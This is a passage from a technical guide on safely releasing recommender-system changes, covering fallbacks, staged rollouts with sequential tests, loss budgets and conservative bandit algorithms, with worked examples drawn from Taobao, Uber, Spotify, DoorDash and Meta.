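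| Part of Taobao | Metric | Change | Nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised goods | Share of visitors who buy | +5.22% | 4.58 to 5.86 |
| Subsidised goods | Sales value | +7.34% | 6.18 to 8.51 |
| Flash sales | Share of visitors who buy | +3.88% | 2.62 to 5.15 |
| Flash sales | Sales value | +4.83% | 4.15 to 5.50 |
| Feed after payment | Share of visitors who buy | +2.24% | 0.10 to 4.43 |
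| Feed after payment | Sales value | +7.17% | 1.56 to 12.77 |
| Home page marketing grid | Share of visitors who click | +1.08% | 0.47 to 1.70 |
| Home page marketing grid | Clicks per view | +0.99% | 0.08 to 1.90 |
| Promotional campaigns | Share of visitors who click | +2.27% | 1.13 to 3.42 |
| Promotional campaigns | Clicks per view | +3.47% | 2.24 to 4.71 |

The *MARS Technical Report* gives positive point estimates and intervals that all lie above zero, two of them only just. It presents the intervals as practical summaries of uncertainty, and some may be too narrow. The intervals for clicks per view treat all views as independent, though many may come from one person, and correcting for this could push the lower limit of 0.08 below zero. The intervals for sales ignore correlation between one day and the next. With ten intervals, a result barely above zero is also weak evidence on its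 own. The five parts are a selection from those where MARS runs, so the results don't show how it did elsewhere.

The tests handled fallback traffic correctly by comparing everyone assigned to MARS with everyone in the control group, including people whose requests fell back. Comparing only successful requests would over-represent people with fresh cache entries, who may be more active shoppers anyway.

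### Valid configurations that recommend badly

In a separate experiment, the Taobao team removed the expert advice from the language model's instructions, such as when to give more weight to likely purchases. The same validator still checked every configuration, and more than 99% of requests used a valid one. The share of visitors who bought something fell by 27% in flash sales and by 5.4% in subsidised goods. With the advice, it rose by 0.2% and 1.6%. These are single estimates without intervals, but a 27% drop is hard to attribute to chance on a site of this size. A 27% drop would take the example feed from 5.00% to 3.65% without triggering a fallback.

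The bounds can't prevent this, because they limit each setting but not its effect. MARS raises each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If one item is twice as likely as another to get a click, the click factor alone makes its score 1.8 times as high at a weight of 0.83, and 2.7 times as high at 1.43. The model can also change the purchase and price weights, drop retrieval methods and skip whole stages, and many allowed choices can together produce a poor list.

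A shorter list of configurations would be easier to inspect. The Taobao team also built a conventional neural network that chooses from 256 fixed configurations, few enough for engineers to try each one in advance. MARS did better than this network in live tests, with 3.36% more visitors buying in subsidised goods and 2.03% more in flash sales. The two systems learned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the shorter list.

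An older proposal from computer systems shows what a fallback needs to catch bad decisions as well as broken ones. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) adds "training wheels" to a learned load balancer, a program that spreads requests over servers. When the longest queue exceeds 100 requests, a simple rule takes over and sends each new request to the shortest queue. In a simulation with ten servers, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of request sizes, then doubled the number of requests, then changed which servers were fast and which were slow. The system collapsed without the rule, but with it the longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times stayed under 100 milliseconds throughout.

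The server can detect a long queue immediately, and the simple rule shortens it as long as the servers can handle the total load. A single request gives no equally clear signal of bad recommendations, since a person who ignores one video may simply be busy. Going back to the baseline also doesn't bring back people who have left. The server can detect some bad lists directly, such as one whose ten items all come from the same seller, but detecting most of them requires comparing results over many requests, as a staged release does.

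### How fallbacks fail

The Amazon Web Services article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues against fallbacks altogether. Fallback code is hard to test and rarely runs in production, so a fault can go unnoticed for months or years until an emergency triggers it. The article's main example is an outage from about 2001. Amazon's web servers looked up delivery speeds in local caches and queried a database directly if a cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and the flood of queries locked up the database. The whole website and Amazon's fulfilment centres worldwide went down. Without the fallback, the pages would only have lacked delivery speeds.

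The argument is strongest against a fallback that needs more computing power than what it replaces. A popularity list stored on every server needs far less than a learned model, so a sudden switch to it is unlikely to cause an overload. An overload is more likely with the production configuration. If cached lists answer 95% of the feed's requests and live models answer the rest, losing the cache multiplies the load on those models by 20. A new release can have a similar effect even when nothing has failed. In the system *TGR* describes, publishing a model version makes incompatible records stale, and the system rebuilds them gradually.

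A kill switch can add load. About 79% of MARS requests go through pre-ranking. If the production configuration uses that stage for every request, switching all traffic to it raises the load on pre-ranking by about 27%. The team has to keep that capacity in reserve, or cap the number of requests that may use the production models and serve the popularity list to the rest.

Silent overuse of the fallback is harder to notice, because a good fallback hides the failure. In offline runs on film ratings, Zhao and colleagues found that one language model failed on 97% of requests. It wrote essays about the films instead of listing item numbers, so the system returned the original order each time. The quality scores looked normal because they matched those of the original order. Only a count of unreadable outputs exposed the fault, and stricter instructions cut the failure rate to between 0.1% and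 about 10%.

On the example feed, such a fault could carry a terrible policy past the floor. If 97% of requests fall back to a baseline that earns 5.00% and the learned policy earns 2.50% on the other 3%, the total is

$$0.97 \times 5.00\% + 0.03 \times 2.50\% = 4.93\%.$$

The policy passes. When an engineer later fixes the output format, the click rate drops to 2.50%.

An overall coverage figure can also hide a group that almost always gets the fallback. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a recommender whose cached predictions covered 96% of items overall, but for media less than 15 minutes old, the cache had an entry only 10% to 20% of the time. People who had just posted something therefore depended mostly on the fallback. To keep the cache complete, the same system loaded a full copy of its stored data every hour, which replaced recent entries with older ones and caused a regular dip in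 the freshness of recommendations.

Fallback requests can also corrupt the next model if the log attributes them to the learned policy. Suppose that the policy shows an item on 1% of requests. A popularity fallback that always shows this item serves 1% of traffic. The real probability is then

$$0.99 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% = 1.99\%.$$

If the log records 1%, the next offline test overrates policies that favour the item, as it does whenever a logged probability is too low.

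A policy trained on mislabelled rewards can even learn to fail. Mao and colleagues had to add a penalty whenever their simple rule took over. Otherwise the policy would have learned to trigger the rule often, because the rule earned better rewards than the policy's early, random choices. Their training method also had to exclude the data the rule produced, which can waste many observations when fallbacks are frequent. A recommender can keep such data for off-policy evaluation if the log contains the correct probabilities.

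### Drills, alerts and log fields

If a fallback is unavoidable, AWS recommends using it all the time. The example feed could serve its popularity list to a random 1% of requests. At a click rate of 4.00%, these 10,000 requests bring in 400 clicks a day instead of 500, so the drill uses up a tenth of the permitted loss. The daily count typically varies by about 20 by chance. A broken list would show up within hours, and a decline to 3.50% within a few days. The random choice matters because ordinary fallbacks happen more often to some people, such as newcomers with no cached list.

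Taobao gets much of this benefit without a drill. Its production configuration serves the control group and the 5% to 15% of requests that fall back, so engineers would soon notice if it broke.

A small drill can't reveal an overload. The Amazon outage happened only because many caches failed together, so a test on one server would have missed the problem. A team can replay peak traffic against the production models with the cache switched off, then repeat the test on live traffic in one region at a quiet hour. It should also use the kill switch on a schedule and measure how long every server takes to respond.

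| Failure | Alert or drill | Log fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent overuse | Alert when the fallback share rises for any model or user group | What the server tried, what it served, and the reason for the change |
| Stale cache | Alert on the age of the oldest 1% of entries served | Creation time, model version and codebook version |
| Broken popularity list | Random 1% of requests | A mark that separates drills from real failures |
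| Overload | Peak traffic with the cache off | Requests and waiting time at each step of the chain |
| Mislabelled data | Daily check that logged probabilities match what users received | The policy that made the final choice and the overall probability of that choice |

Zhao and colleagues record most of the fields in the first row for each customer group, along with the time each stage takes and the share of readable outputs. The reason for a fallback is especially useful to an on-call engineer diagnosing a problem. A rise in timeouts suggests too little capacity, a rise in expired entries suggests a problem with the background job that refreshes the cache, and a rise in failed checks right after a release suggests that the new version and the stored data don't match.

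## Releasing to a growing share of users with a stopping rule

The checks so far can find a missing table or an estimate that is too good to trust, but the team can learn whether users like the new recommendations only by showing them to live users. In a staged release, the team gives the candidate to a few users first and adds more as evidence accumulates.

### From a shadow run to a holdout

A typical release has five stages:

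1. In a shadow run, the server sends copies of live requests to the candidate and records its answers, while users still see the baseline's. The records show crashes, slow responses and lists that look nothing like the baseline's. They contain no clicks on the candidate's lists, because nobody sees them.
2. A canary, here 1% of users, receives the candidate.
3. The team raises the share in steps, for example to 5%, 20% and 50%, and compares the candidate with a control group that keeps the baseline.
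4. At full release, nearly everyone gets the candidate. Going from 50% to 100% doubles the load on its servers, and Ankargren, in *Experiment like Spotify*, warns that an overload may appear only at this point.
5. A small holdout stays on the baseline for months, to reveal slow losses such as people leaving the app.

The size of a canary limits the total damage. On the example feed, 1% of users make 10,000 requests a day and normally click 500 times. If the candidate showed them only blank pages, the feed would lose those 500 clicks, half of the permitted loss. But those users would have no feed, so the team also needs a rule for when to stop.

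### What each stage can detect

Suppose that the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the baseline's click rate is $p$ and the fall is $\delta$, a one-sided test needs about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent requests in each arm, meaning the group on the candidate and the group on the baseline. A fall from 5.00% to 4.90% takes about 590,000 requests per arm. A fall to 4.00% is ten times as large and takes a hundredth of the data, about 5,900.

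| Users on the candidate | Requests a day | Time to detect a fall to 4.90% | Time to detect a fall to 4.00% | Clicks lost a day at 4.00% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 59 days | 14 hours | 100 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | 500 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 3 days | 42 minutes | 2,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 1.2 days | 17 minutes | 5,000 |

Early stages therefore detect only large faults. Two days at 1% of users without triggering the stopping rule make it unlikely that the click rate has fallen below about 4.5%, but they give almost no evidence about whether it is still above the 4.90% floor.

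Using the other 99% of users as the control group would cut the 59 days to about 30. However, *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) keeps the two arms the same size to avoid Simpson's paradox. Suppose users of both versions click on 5.0% of items on Friday and 4.6% on Saturday, and the team raises the candidate's share from 1% to 50% overnight. Nearly all of the candidate's data then come from Saturday, while most of the baseline's come from Friday. Over the two days the candidate averages 4.61% and the baseline 4.87%, although the versions are equally good. With equal arms, both averages shift by the same amount.

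### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

The sample-size formula assumes that the team checks the result once, after collecting all the data. During a release, engineers check every day or hour and stop as soon as something seems wrong. The measured difference between two identical versions fluctuates by chance, so each check is another opportunity to mistake a large fluctuation for a real difference. With an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced checks, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. A freeCodeCamp tutorial puts the rate for people who keep checking at close to 30%.

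A sequential test allows for this. Uber's framework uses the mixture sequential probability ratio test (mSPRT), which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses: that the versions are equal, and that they differ by some unknown amount. Let $d$ be the observed difference in click rate, $V$ the variance of that difference, and $\tau$ a setting whose square root is the typical size of the differences that the team cares about. The test statistic is

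$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\tau}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\tau\, d^2}{2V(V+\tau)}\right),$$

and the rule is to stop when $\Lambda \ge 1/\alpha$. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is 20. If the versions are equal, $\Lambda$ averages 1 at every moment, and a ratio with this property has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The limit covers the whole test, so engineers can look as often as they like.

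The same rule gives an interval for the true difference that remains valid at every look:

$$d \;\pm\; \sqrt{\frac{V(V+\tau)}{\tau}\left(2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{V+\tau}{V}\right)}.$$

For the example feed, the team could return to the baseline when the whole interval is below zero, proceed to full release when the whole interval is above −0.10 percentage points, and otherwise keep collecting data. An interval from −0.08 to −0.01 would meet both conditions, since the candidate is worse than the baseline but within the permitted loss. The team has to decide in advance what to do then.

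Continuous monitoring requires more data. With 590,000 requests per arm and $\tau$ set for a difference of 0.10 points, the sequential test gives an alarm at an observed difference of 0.12 points, compared with 0.08 for a single two-sided test. Zhao, Liu and Deb fitted a formula for the number of observations per arm that detects a difference $\delta$ with probability $1-\beta$:

$$N \approx (0.35 - 0.79\ln\beta)\;\frac{v_1+v_2}{\delta^2}\left(\ln\Big(2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right),$$

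where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of single observations in the two arms. Detecting a fall to 4.90% with 80% probability then takes about 1.2 million requests per arm, twice as many as the single one-sided test. When the fall is real, though, the test usually stops earlier, after about 740,000 on average.

Suppose the feed spends one day each at 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. After four days, each arm has 760,000 requests, and the chance of having caught a fall to 4.90% is only about 58%. Another day at 50% raises that chance to 82%. If the two versions have performed equally, the interval is ±0.107 points after four days and ±0.084 after five, so the rule above allows the full release only after the fifth day.

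Group sequential tests are an alternative to the mSPRT. The team plans a series of looks at the data and divides the permitted error among them. With five evenly spaced looks, for example, a threshold of about 1.6% at each one keeps the total at 5%. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* explains why the company prefers these tests. In Spotify's simulations, they had the highest power when the team could estimate the maximum sample size in advance. The mSPRT is more convenient when nobody knows how long a stage will last.

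Netflix also monitors its canaries continuously. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) compares whole distributions instead of averages, which suits measures such as waiting time, where an average can hide the slowest requests. For errors, a test can use counts, as in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek). If two arms of equal size have the same error rate, each new error is equally likely to come from either arm, even when the total number of errors rises and falls with traffic. Fifteen errors in the canary and one in the control group are therefore suspicious.

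### Uber's staged rollouts

Like the offline bound, the formulas above treat requests from the same person as independent. If each person on the example feed made ten requests during the test, and the correlation between any two of them were 0.05, the variance would be 1.45 times as large, and the test would need about 850,000 requests instead of 590,000.

Uber's correction, the delete-a-group jackknife, randomly divides the users in each arm into $R$ groups, such as ten. It then computes the average $R$ times, leaving out a different group each time:

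$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{R-1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(\bar X_{(r)} - \bar X\big)^2,$$

where $\bar X_{(r)}$ is the average without group $r$. Because all of a person's requests are in the same group, the variation between these averages reflects the correlation. The system has to store only totals for each group, not every event, so it can update the variance quickly. Zhao and colleagues at Uber tried the method on a week of real data with an hourly test, 168 looks in all. The uncorrected sequential test had too many false alarms, while the jackknife kept them below 5% and detected real differences about as often as two methods that require the raw events.

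Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 1)* (2023) points out that shorter time windows produce several measurements per user, which complicates the design of a sequential test. A test that allows for repeated looks at the data doesn't automatically account for repeated measurements of the same user.

In Uber's framework, the monitoring test decides when to stop, and a separate rule decides how fast to expand. Zhao and colleagues compare three such rules:

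- A time-based ramp follows a fixed schedule, such as 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% on successive days, unless the monitor gives an alarm.
- A power-based ramp calculates how many users the test needs to detect the smallest difference that matters. If the observed difference is larger than that, fewer users are enough, so the next stage is smaller. A cap limits each step.
- A risk-based ramp expands as fast as it can while keeping the probability of exceeding a total loss $C$ below a limit $R$.

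The risk-based rule starts with an estimate of the difference, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, which combines the data so far with a prior assumption. The largest permitted number of new observations is

$$n_{\text{next}} = \max\left(\frac{-C}{s\,\Phi^{-1}(R) + m} - n_{\text{so far}},\; 0\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(R)$ is the normal quantile, −1.28 for a 10% risk. Suppose that the example feed's team accepts a 10% risk of losing more than 1,000 clicks in total during the ramp, and relies on the data alone. If a day's canary of 10,000 requests shows no difference, the next stage can have about 243,000 requests, or 24% of a day's traffic. If the canary is 0.2 points worse than the control group, the limit falls to about 158,000. Uber's tests began with a pessimistic prior, which keeps the first steps smaller. The ramp also stops at 50%, where a power calculation decides on full release.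 A team that copies the published formula for the next share should check it first, because its minimum and maximum are the wrong way round. As printed, the formula sets a lower limit of 50% instead of an upper one.

The researchers tested the ramps on data from one real release that had caused no harm. In 200 runs they split the users at random and changed nothing, and in another 200 they also worsened a measure with a mean of 0.7 by an average of 5%.

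| Ramp | Hours to detect the fault | Hours to full release without a fault | Observations before detection | Faulty runs that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slower | 58 | 67 | 11,126 | 12% |
| Time-based, faster | 52 | 63 | 10,981 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 9,282 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 9,438 | 12% |

All four versions detected at least 97% of the faults and raised false alarms in at most 1.5% of the harmless runs. The risk-based ramp was the fastest, and it exceeded the limit 12% of the time, close to the intended 10%. The slower fixed schedule exceeded the limit equally often here, but only half as often on simulated data (5% against 10%). The advantage of the risk-based ramp is mainly speed at a chosen level of risk. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a time-based ramp, which is easier to build.

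These results transfer poorly to click rates. A single test needs about 2,100 observations per arm to detect a 5% relative change in a measure with a mean of 0.7. It needs about 94,000 per arm to detect the same relative change in the example feed's click rate, from 5.00% to 4.75%, because clicks are rare and their random variation is large compared with the average.

Uber's engineering account of Auto Rollouts describes a production system that monitors events such as sign-ins, trip requests and crashes, and reverts a feature when the difference between the arms exceeds a threshold. For a measure with a mean of about 0.8, the system needs around 18,000 users across both arms to be 90% confident that there is no regression larger than 3%. Uber credits it with thousands of autonomous rollouts and a doubling of release speed. Slightly duller recommendations would not cause crashes, so a recommender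 team would have to add clicks or satisfaction to the monitored measures.

### Tolerances at DoorDash and Spotify

The delivery company DoorDash has written rules for handling a proven loss that is within the permitted limit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safeguarding app health and consumer experience with metric-aware rollouts* that the owner of each quality metric sets a tolerance for it. The platform first checks a few composite metrics, such as the share of slow, failed or crashed page loads. If one gets significantly worse, the platform pauses the release, alerts the team and breaks the metric down by page and type of fault.

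If the loss is within the tolerance, the team can continue after the metric's owner approves a "clawback plan", which commits the team to repairing the damage by the following quarter. If the loss exceeds the tolerance, the platform blocks further release unless the company's leadership grants an exception. Fully automatic rollback was still a goal in 2024. The budget allows for good ideas whose early versions may be slow, but unrepaired losses can still add up over several releases without a cap on their total.

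DoorDash corrects for the number of metrics it tests, because each additional one is another chance of a false alarm. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* concludes that guardrails need no correction for false positives but do need more power. The practices differ because DoorDash stops a release when it finds evidence of harm, whereas Spotify allows one only when it finds evidence that any harm is below a limit. Under Spotify's rule, a version that breaks one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail's test, however many others there are. But a good version has to pass every test, and with five independent guardrails at 80% power each, it would do so only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). Raising that to 80% takes about 96% power per guardrail, which increases the example feed's requirement from 590,000 requests per arm to about 1.1 million.

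Spotify separates releases (rollouts) from tests of new ideas (A/B tests). According to Ankargren, an A/B test runs on a fixed share of users and measures both success and guardrail metrics. In a rollout, engineers can raise or lower the share of users as it runs, and they monitor only guardrail metrics, always with sequential tests. Every experiment must include company-wide guardrails, such as app stability, and feature-specific ones.

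Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, first says that guardrails detected a regression in 42% of experiments, but later describes the 42% as changes that "either didn't improve the target metric or degraded something else that mattered." The second description includes changes that merely failed to help, so the figure can't serve as a rate of harmful updates. Spotify also reported the figure itself, on a site that sells its experimentation software.

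### Changing everyone slightly

A canary gives a few people an entirely new version. The alternative is to give everyone a very small change and increase it each day. Meta does this when it removes input features, the information about users and items that its ad-ranking models use to make predictions. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that withholds a feature from a growing share of requests. The models keep training on new data with the same gaps, so they gradually learn to predict without it.

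When Meta removed 50 important features at once in a live test, performance fell by 0.83% during the rollout, compared with 0.37% when the features were faded out gradually. After the abrupt removal, the model also needed 7 to 10 billion additional training examples to recover. Di and colleagues recommend fading by 1% to 2% a day in production, although their deployment record lists 2% to 5% a day for 2026. At 1% a day, removing a feature takes more than three months.

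An A/B test determines a safe rate for fading out features before the rollout begins. During the rollout, the system monitors prediction error and business results, and it can automatically pause the rollout or restore the features if either crosses a threshold. Restoring them takes only a configuration change, but the model has meanwhile adapted to their absence, so a late rollback gives the old inputs to a changed model. Di and colleagues warn that features with strong interactions may still require a full retraining, since even a small change in coverage can have a disproportionate effect.

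Fading makes harm per person small and hard to see. If the example feed's click rate fell by 0.37%, from 5.00% to 4.98%, a test with half the users in each arm would need about 34 days to detect the drop. Without a control group, the team could not tell such a loss from a seasonal change.

A team can use a new policy for every request from 10% of users, or for a random 10% of everyone's requests. The second option keeps a bad policy from controlling anyone's whole feed, but the team can't tell whether the new policy drives people away, because everyone gets the same mixture of old and new. A cautious team could start by mixing the policies in a small canary release, then move to separate groups of users once it has ruled out serious faults.

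### When both versions learn from the same data

Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but if both models train on a common log, each learns from the other's choices and neither performs as it would alone. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

On the example feed, the baseline uses 5% of its requests to explore items that people click on less. A candidate that stopped exploring would immediately gain about 0.06 percentage points. During the test, it would still learn about new items because the baseline's users try them out. After full release, no users would be trying them out, and the candidate's recommendations could gradually become worse than the baseline's.

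Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that, in a simple model, sharing data between two algorithms can reverse the result of a test comparing them. An algorithm that always picks the apparent best item can settle on the wrong one, and its losses then grow in proportion to the number of requests. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its total loss stays below a fixed amount, so it appears to be the better algorithm. If the worse algorithm is instead one that explores too much, the test in this model still identifies it correctly.

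A staged release can reveal the reversal. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the test has chosen the wrong version. For example, overall performance might fall from 5.00% when the candidate has 10% of users to 4.93% when it has 50%, even though the candidate beats the baseline at both stages. A seasonal dip could produce the same pattern, so a team would need to repeat the comparison or run different shares in similar regions at the same time.

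Brennan and colleagues examine three designs that reduce the bias:

| Design | How it separates the versions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each model trains only on data from its own users. | Both models have less data than they would after release. |
| Cluster-randomised | Groups of similar users, such as countries, receive the same version. | Estimates are less precise, and some data still cross between groups. |
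| Co-diverted | Each version has its own users and its own items. | Each user can see only part of the catalogue. |

In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, bias in an ordinary test sometimes exaggerated an algorithm's success almost tenfold. All three designs reduced this bias under the main settings. The co-diverted design reduced it most and clusters least.

In a test on a real platform that assigned 25% of countries to a version with more recently published content, people in the other countries also began to consume more of it. The increase was larger in countries whose tastes overlapped more with those of the test countries. Shared training data would produce this pattern, but Brennan and colleagues caution that their before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof.

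Keeping each version's data separate works badly for a small canary. With 1% of the traffic, the candidate would log each rarely shown item about ten times a day and the baseline would log it 990 times, so the candidate would look worse for lack of data. The team can fix this by making the two arms equal in size, giving each its own log, and leaving the remaining users out of the comparison. On the example feed, shared data are acceptable at 1%, where the team is looking for severe faults. The test used to decide on full release should have separate logs, at least when the versions explore differently or retrain during the test.

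### Who decides

A stopping rule can end a release automatically, but someone has to choose its limits, deal with borderline results and decide what to do when a version suits only some users. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a platform at Tencent on which language-model agents run the analyses and people make these decisions. In one application, a learned model replaced hand-written rules for recommendations in a telecom payment product. Among customers of one carrier, revenue per thousand views rose by 10% to 31% in four regional groups and stayed about the same in three. For a second carrier, the analysis found nine groups in which the model was likely to earn less than the rules, and the operator returned those groups to the hand-written rules.

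Ao and colleagues estimate an expected gain of 14% to 45% from that decision, but they don't give intervals for the individual groups or correct for having examined many. Groups picked for their bad results have usually had some bad luck too, so they tend to improve on their own. Suppose the example feed has fifty equal groups, and a one-day test gives half of each group a candidate identical to the baseline. By chance alone, the nine worst groups would appear to be about 9% below the baseline. Switching them back would seem to produce a gain of about 10% but would change nothing. To find out whether switching helps, the team can leave a random part of each group on the model and compare it with the rest on new data.

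The people running a staged release also need to know which version users received, because a change that never reached users would look safe. In another Tencent application, operators adjusted each item's ranking weight, but a separate traffic-limiting system changed those weights before they took effect. For one item, the effective weight was 67 times lower than the configured one.

*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how NetEase uses language-model agents to develop changes to the recommender of a gaming-community app. The agents propose changes, write the code, train the models and evaluate them offline. Engineers then choose which candidates enter A/B tests, and candidates need approval in a formal Launch Review before full release. The agents completed 1,586 offline evaluations. Nine Launch Reviews recorded improvements, and in eight of them the total time that people spent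 on content rose by between 1.0% and 1.7%. These records cover only successful launches, so they don't show how many candidates failed.

A weakness in the offline stage makes the later human decisions more important. A candidate becomes the baseline for the next experiments after a single run if its score exceeds the current version's by a set amount. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues at NetEase, that amount was about 0.001, while the middle half of all measured changes spanned about 0.0012, and the system did not measure how much scores vary between identical runs. A lucky result can therefore replace the baseline, and a series of them looks like steady progress. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet" and propose repeating the evaluation before a candidate becomes the baseline. Offline luck doesn't help a candidate in the live test, where it has to outperform a control group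 of real users over the same period.

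## Exploring on live traffic within a loss budget

Even after a successful release, the platform has to keep exploring new and rarely shown items, and many of them will do worse than the items they replace. A team can set a loss budget, which is the number of clicks it is willing to lose, and stop exploring when it reaches that number.

Theorists call the underlying task a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. At each step, a learner picks one option and sees only that option's reward. A common algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), picks the option with the highest plausible reward. It learns quickly but does not limit its losses while learning.

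### One request at a time

Wu and colleagues add a check to UCB. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats the baseline policy as one of the options and goes through the same steps for every request:

1. For each alternative, use the clicks so far to calculate a range that very probably contains its true click rate.
2. Propose the option whose range has the highest upper end.
3. Add up the lower ends for everything shown so far, plus the lower end for the proposed option. This is the worst plausible total if the proposal goes ahead.
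4. Accept the proposal if that total is at least the floor for the same number of requests. Otherwise, let the baseline choose.

If $I_s$ is the option that the system took at request $s$, $J$ is the proposal at request $t$, $\underline{\mu}$ is the lower end of an option's range and $\mu_0$ is the baseline's known reward, the test is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \underline{\mu}_{I_s} + \underline{\mu}_J \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0.$$

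Suppose that the example feed runs on the baseline for a day. Its 1,000,000 requests bring in 50,000 clicks, which is 1,000 more than the floor requires. The algorithm then proposes a little-tested item whose click rate could be as low as 3.0%. Compared with the floor of 4.90%, every 100 showings could use up 1.9 clicks, so the budget pays for

$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.049 - 0.030} \approx 52{,}600$$

exploratory requests. The baseline's own random exploration already uses 50,000 requests a day, but it spreads them evenly over 50 items. The algorithm can concentrate on the items that might turn out to be the best.

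The real loss is usually smaller than the budget allows for. If people click on the item 3.8% of the time, the 52,600 requests produce about 630 fewer clicks than the baseline would have. The algorithm also recalculates the whole sum as evidence arrives. If the lower end of the item's estimated click rate rises to 3.5%, the algorithm applies that rate to all earlier showings too, which returns about 260 clicks to the budget.

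An item that nobody has seen uses up the budget faster, because the lower end of its range is zero. Every 100 showings use up 4.9 clicks, so the same budget allows only 20,400 showings. How quickly the lower end rises depends on the formula for the range. The simplest one that Wu and colleagues offer subtracts $\sqrt{2\ln(KT^3/\delta)/T}$ from the average after $T$ showings, where $K$ is the number of alternatives. With 50 alternatives and $\delta = 5\%$, an item with a click rate of 5% would keep a lower end of zero until the feed had shown it about 30,000 times, which would use up a day and a half's budget. The formula allows for rewards with a standard deviation of about 1, but clicks at this rate have a standard deviation of 0.22, so a range designed for clicks would be much narrower.

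### The price of the constraint

Regret measures what a learner loses by not knowing the best option from the start. It is the expected reward from always choosing that option minus the expected reward of the choices the learner made. Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their algorithm satisfies the constraint throughout and its regret after $n$ requests is

$$R_n = O\!\left(\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}\right),$$

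where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$, and the $O$ means that the formula leaves out constant multipliers. Ordinary UCB has the first term as well. It roughly doubles when the number of requests quadruples, so the average loss per request shrinks. The other term is the price of the constraint. Its denominator, $\alpha\mu_0$, is what one baseline request adds to the budget, or 0.001 clicks on the example feed. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the price.

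A team could instead run the baseline until the budget covered everything that UCB might lose, then let UCB explore freely. If UCB could lose up to 50,000 clicks, the example feed would try nothing new for 50 days. In the worst case, this plan multiplies the regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 1,000 for the feed, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of roughly $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in every case.

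Staying within the loss budget reduces total reward much less when the baseline is already close to the best option and most of the alternatives are clearly bad. The algorithm then drops the bad alternatives quickly and loses little on the requests it leaves to the baseline. A mature recommender may well be in this position, although it also has the least to gain from exploring.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated problem with a baseline worth 0.5, one better option worth 0.6 and three worse ones worth 0.4. With a permitted loss of 10%, it eventually did nearly as well as unconstrained UCB. Another algorithm, which had to meet the loss limit only at the end, had lower regret but exceeded it in the early rounds.

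### Sharing evidence between items

Conservative UCB learns about each option separately and ignores differences between users, which makes it impractical for a large personalised catalogue. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each choice by features, such as the topic of a video and the age of the user, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. Clicks on one cooking video then also provide evidence about others.

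The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the data. It proposes the item that would do best under any of these weights, then checks whether the total reward would stay above the floor even under the weights that make it lowest. If not, it uses the baseline. The number of requests left to the baseline stays below a limit that does not grow with time. But that limit can be very high, because it grows with the square of the number of features. For 100 features, the formula for the limit includes a factor of 1.14 million.

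A recommender still needs to explore, even with years of baseline data. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that these data can be enough to estimate the baseline's value accurately but leave the feature weights uncertain, because the baseline shows only some combinations of features.

### Why the early algorithms explore too little

Both algorithms often stay with the baseline for much longer than they need to. Garcelon and colleagues identify loose lower bounds as one cause. Suppose the example feed has shown 50 items 1,000 times each, and each item got 38 clicks. A lower bound two standard deviations below the average allows for 12 fewer clicks per item. Adding up the lower bounds therefore allows for 600 fewer clicks in total, as if all 50 items had each got 12 extra clicks by chance. Two standard deviations of the total of 1,900 clicks come to only 86.

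The improved algorithm, CLUCB2, adds up the rewards received and subtracts a single allowance for chance. If the most promising item is too risky, it chooses the next most promising one that fits within the loss budget, and returns to the baseline only if none does.

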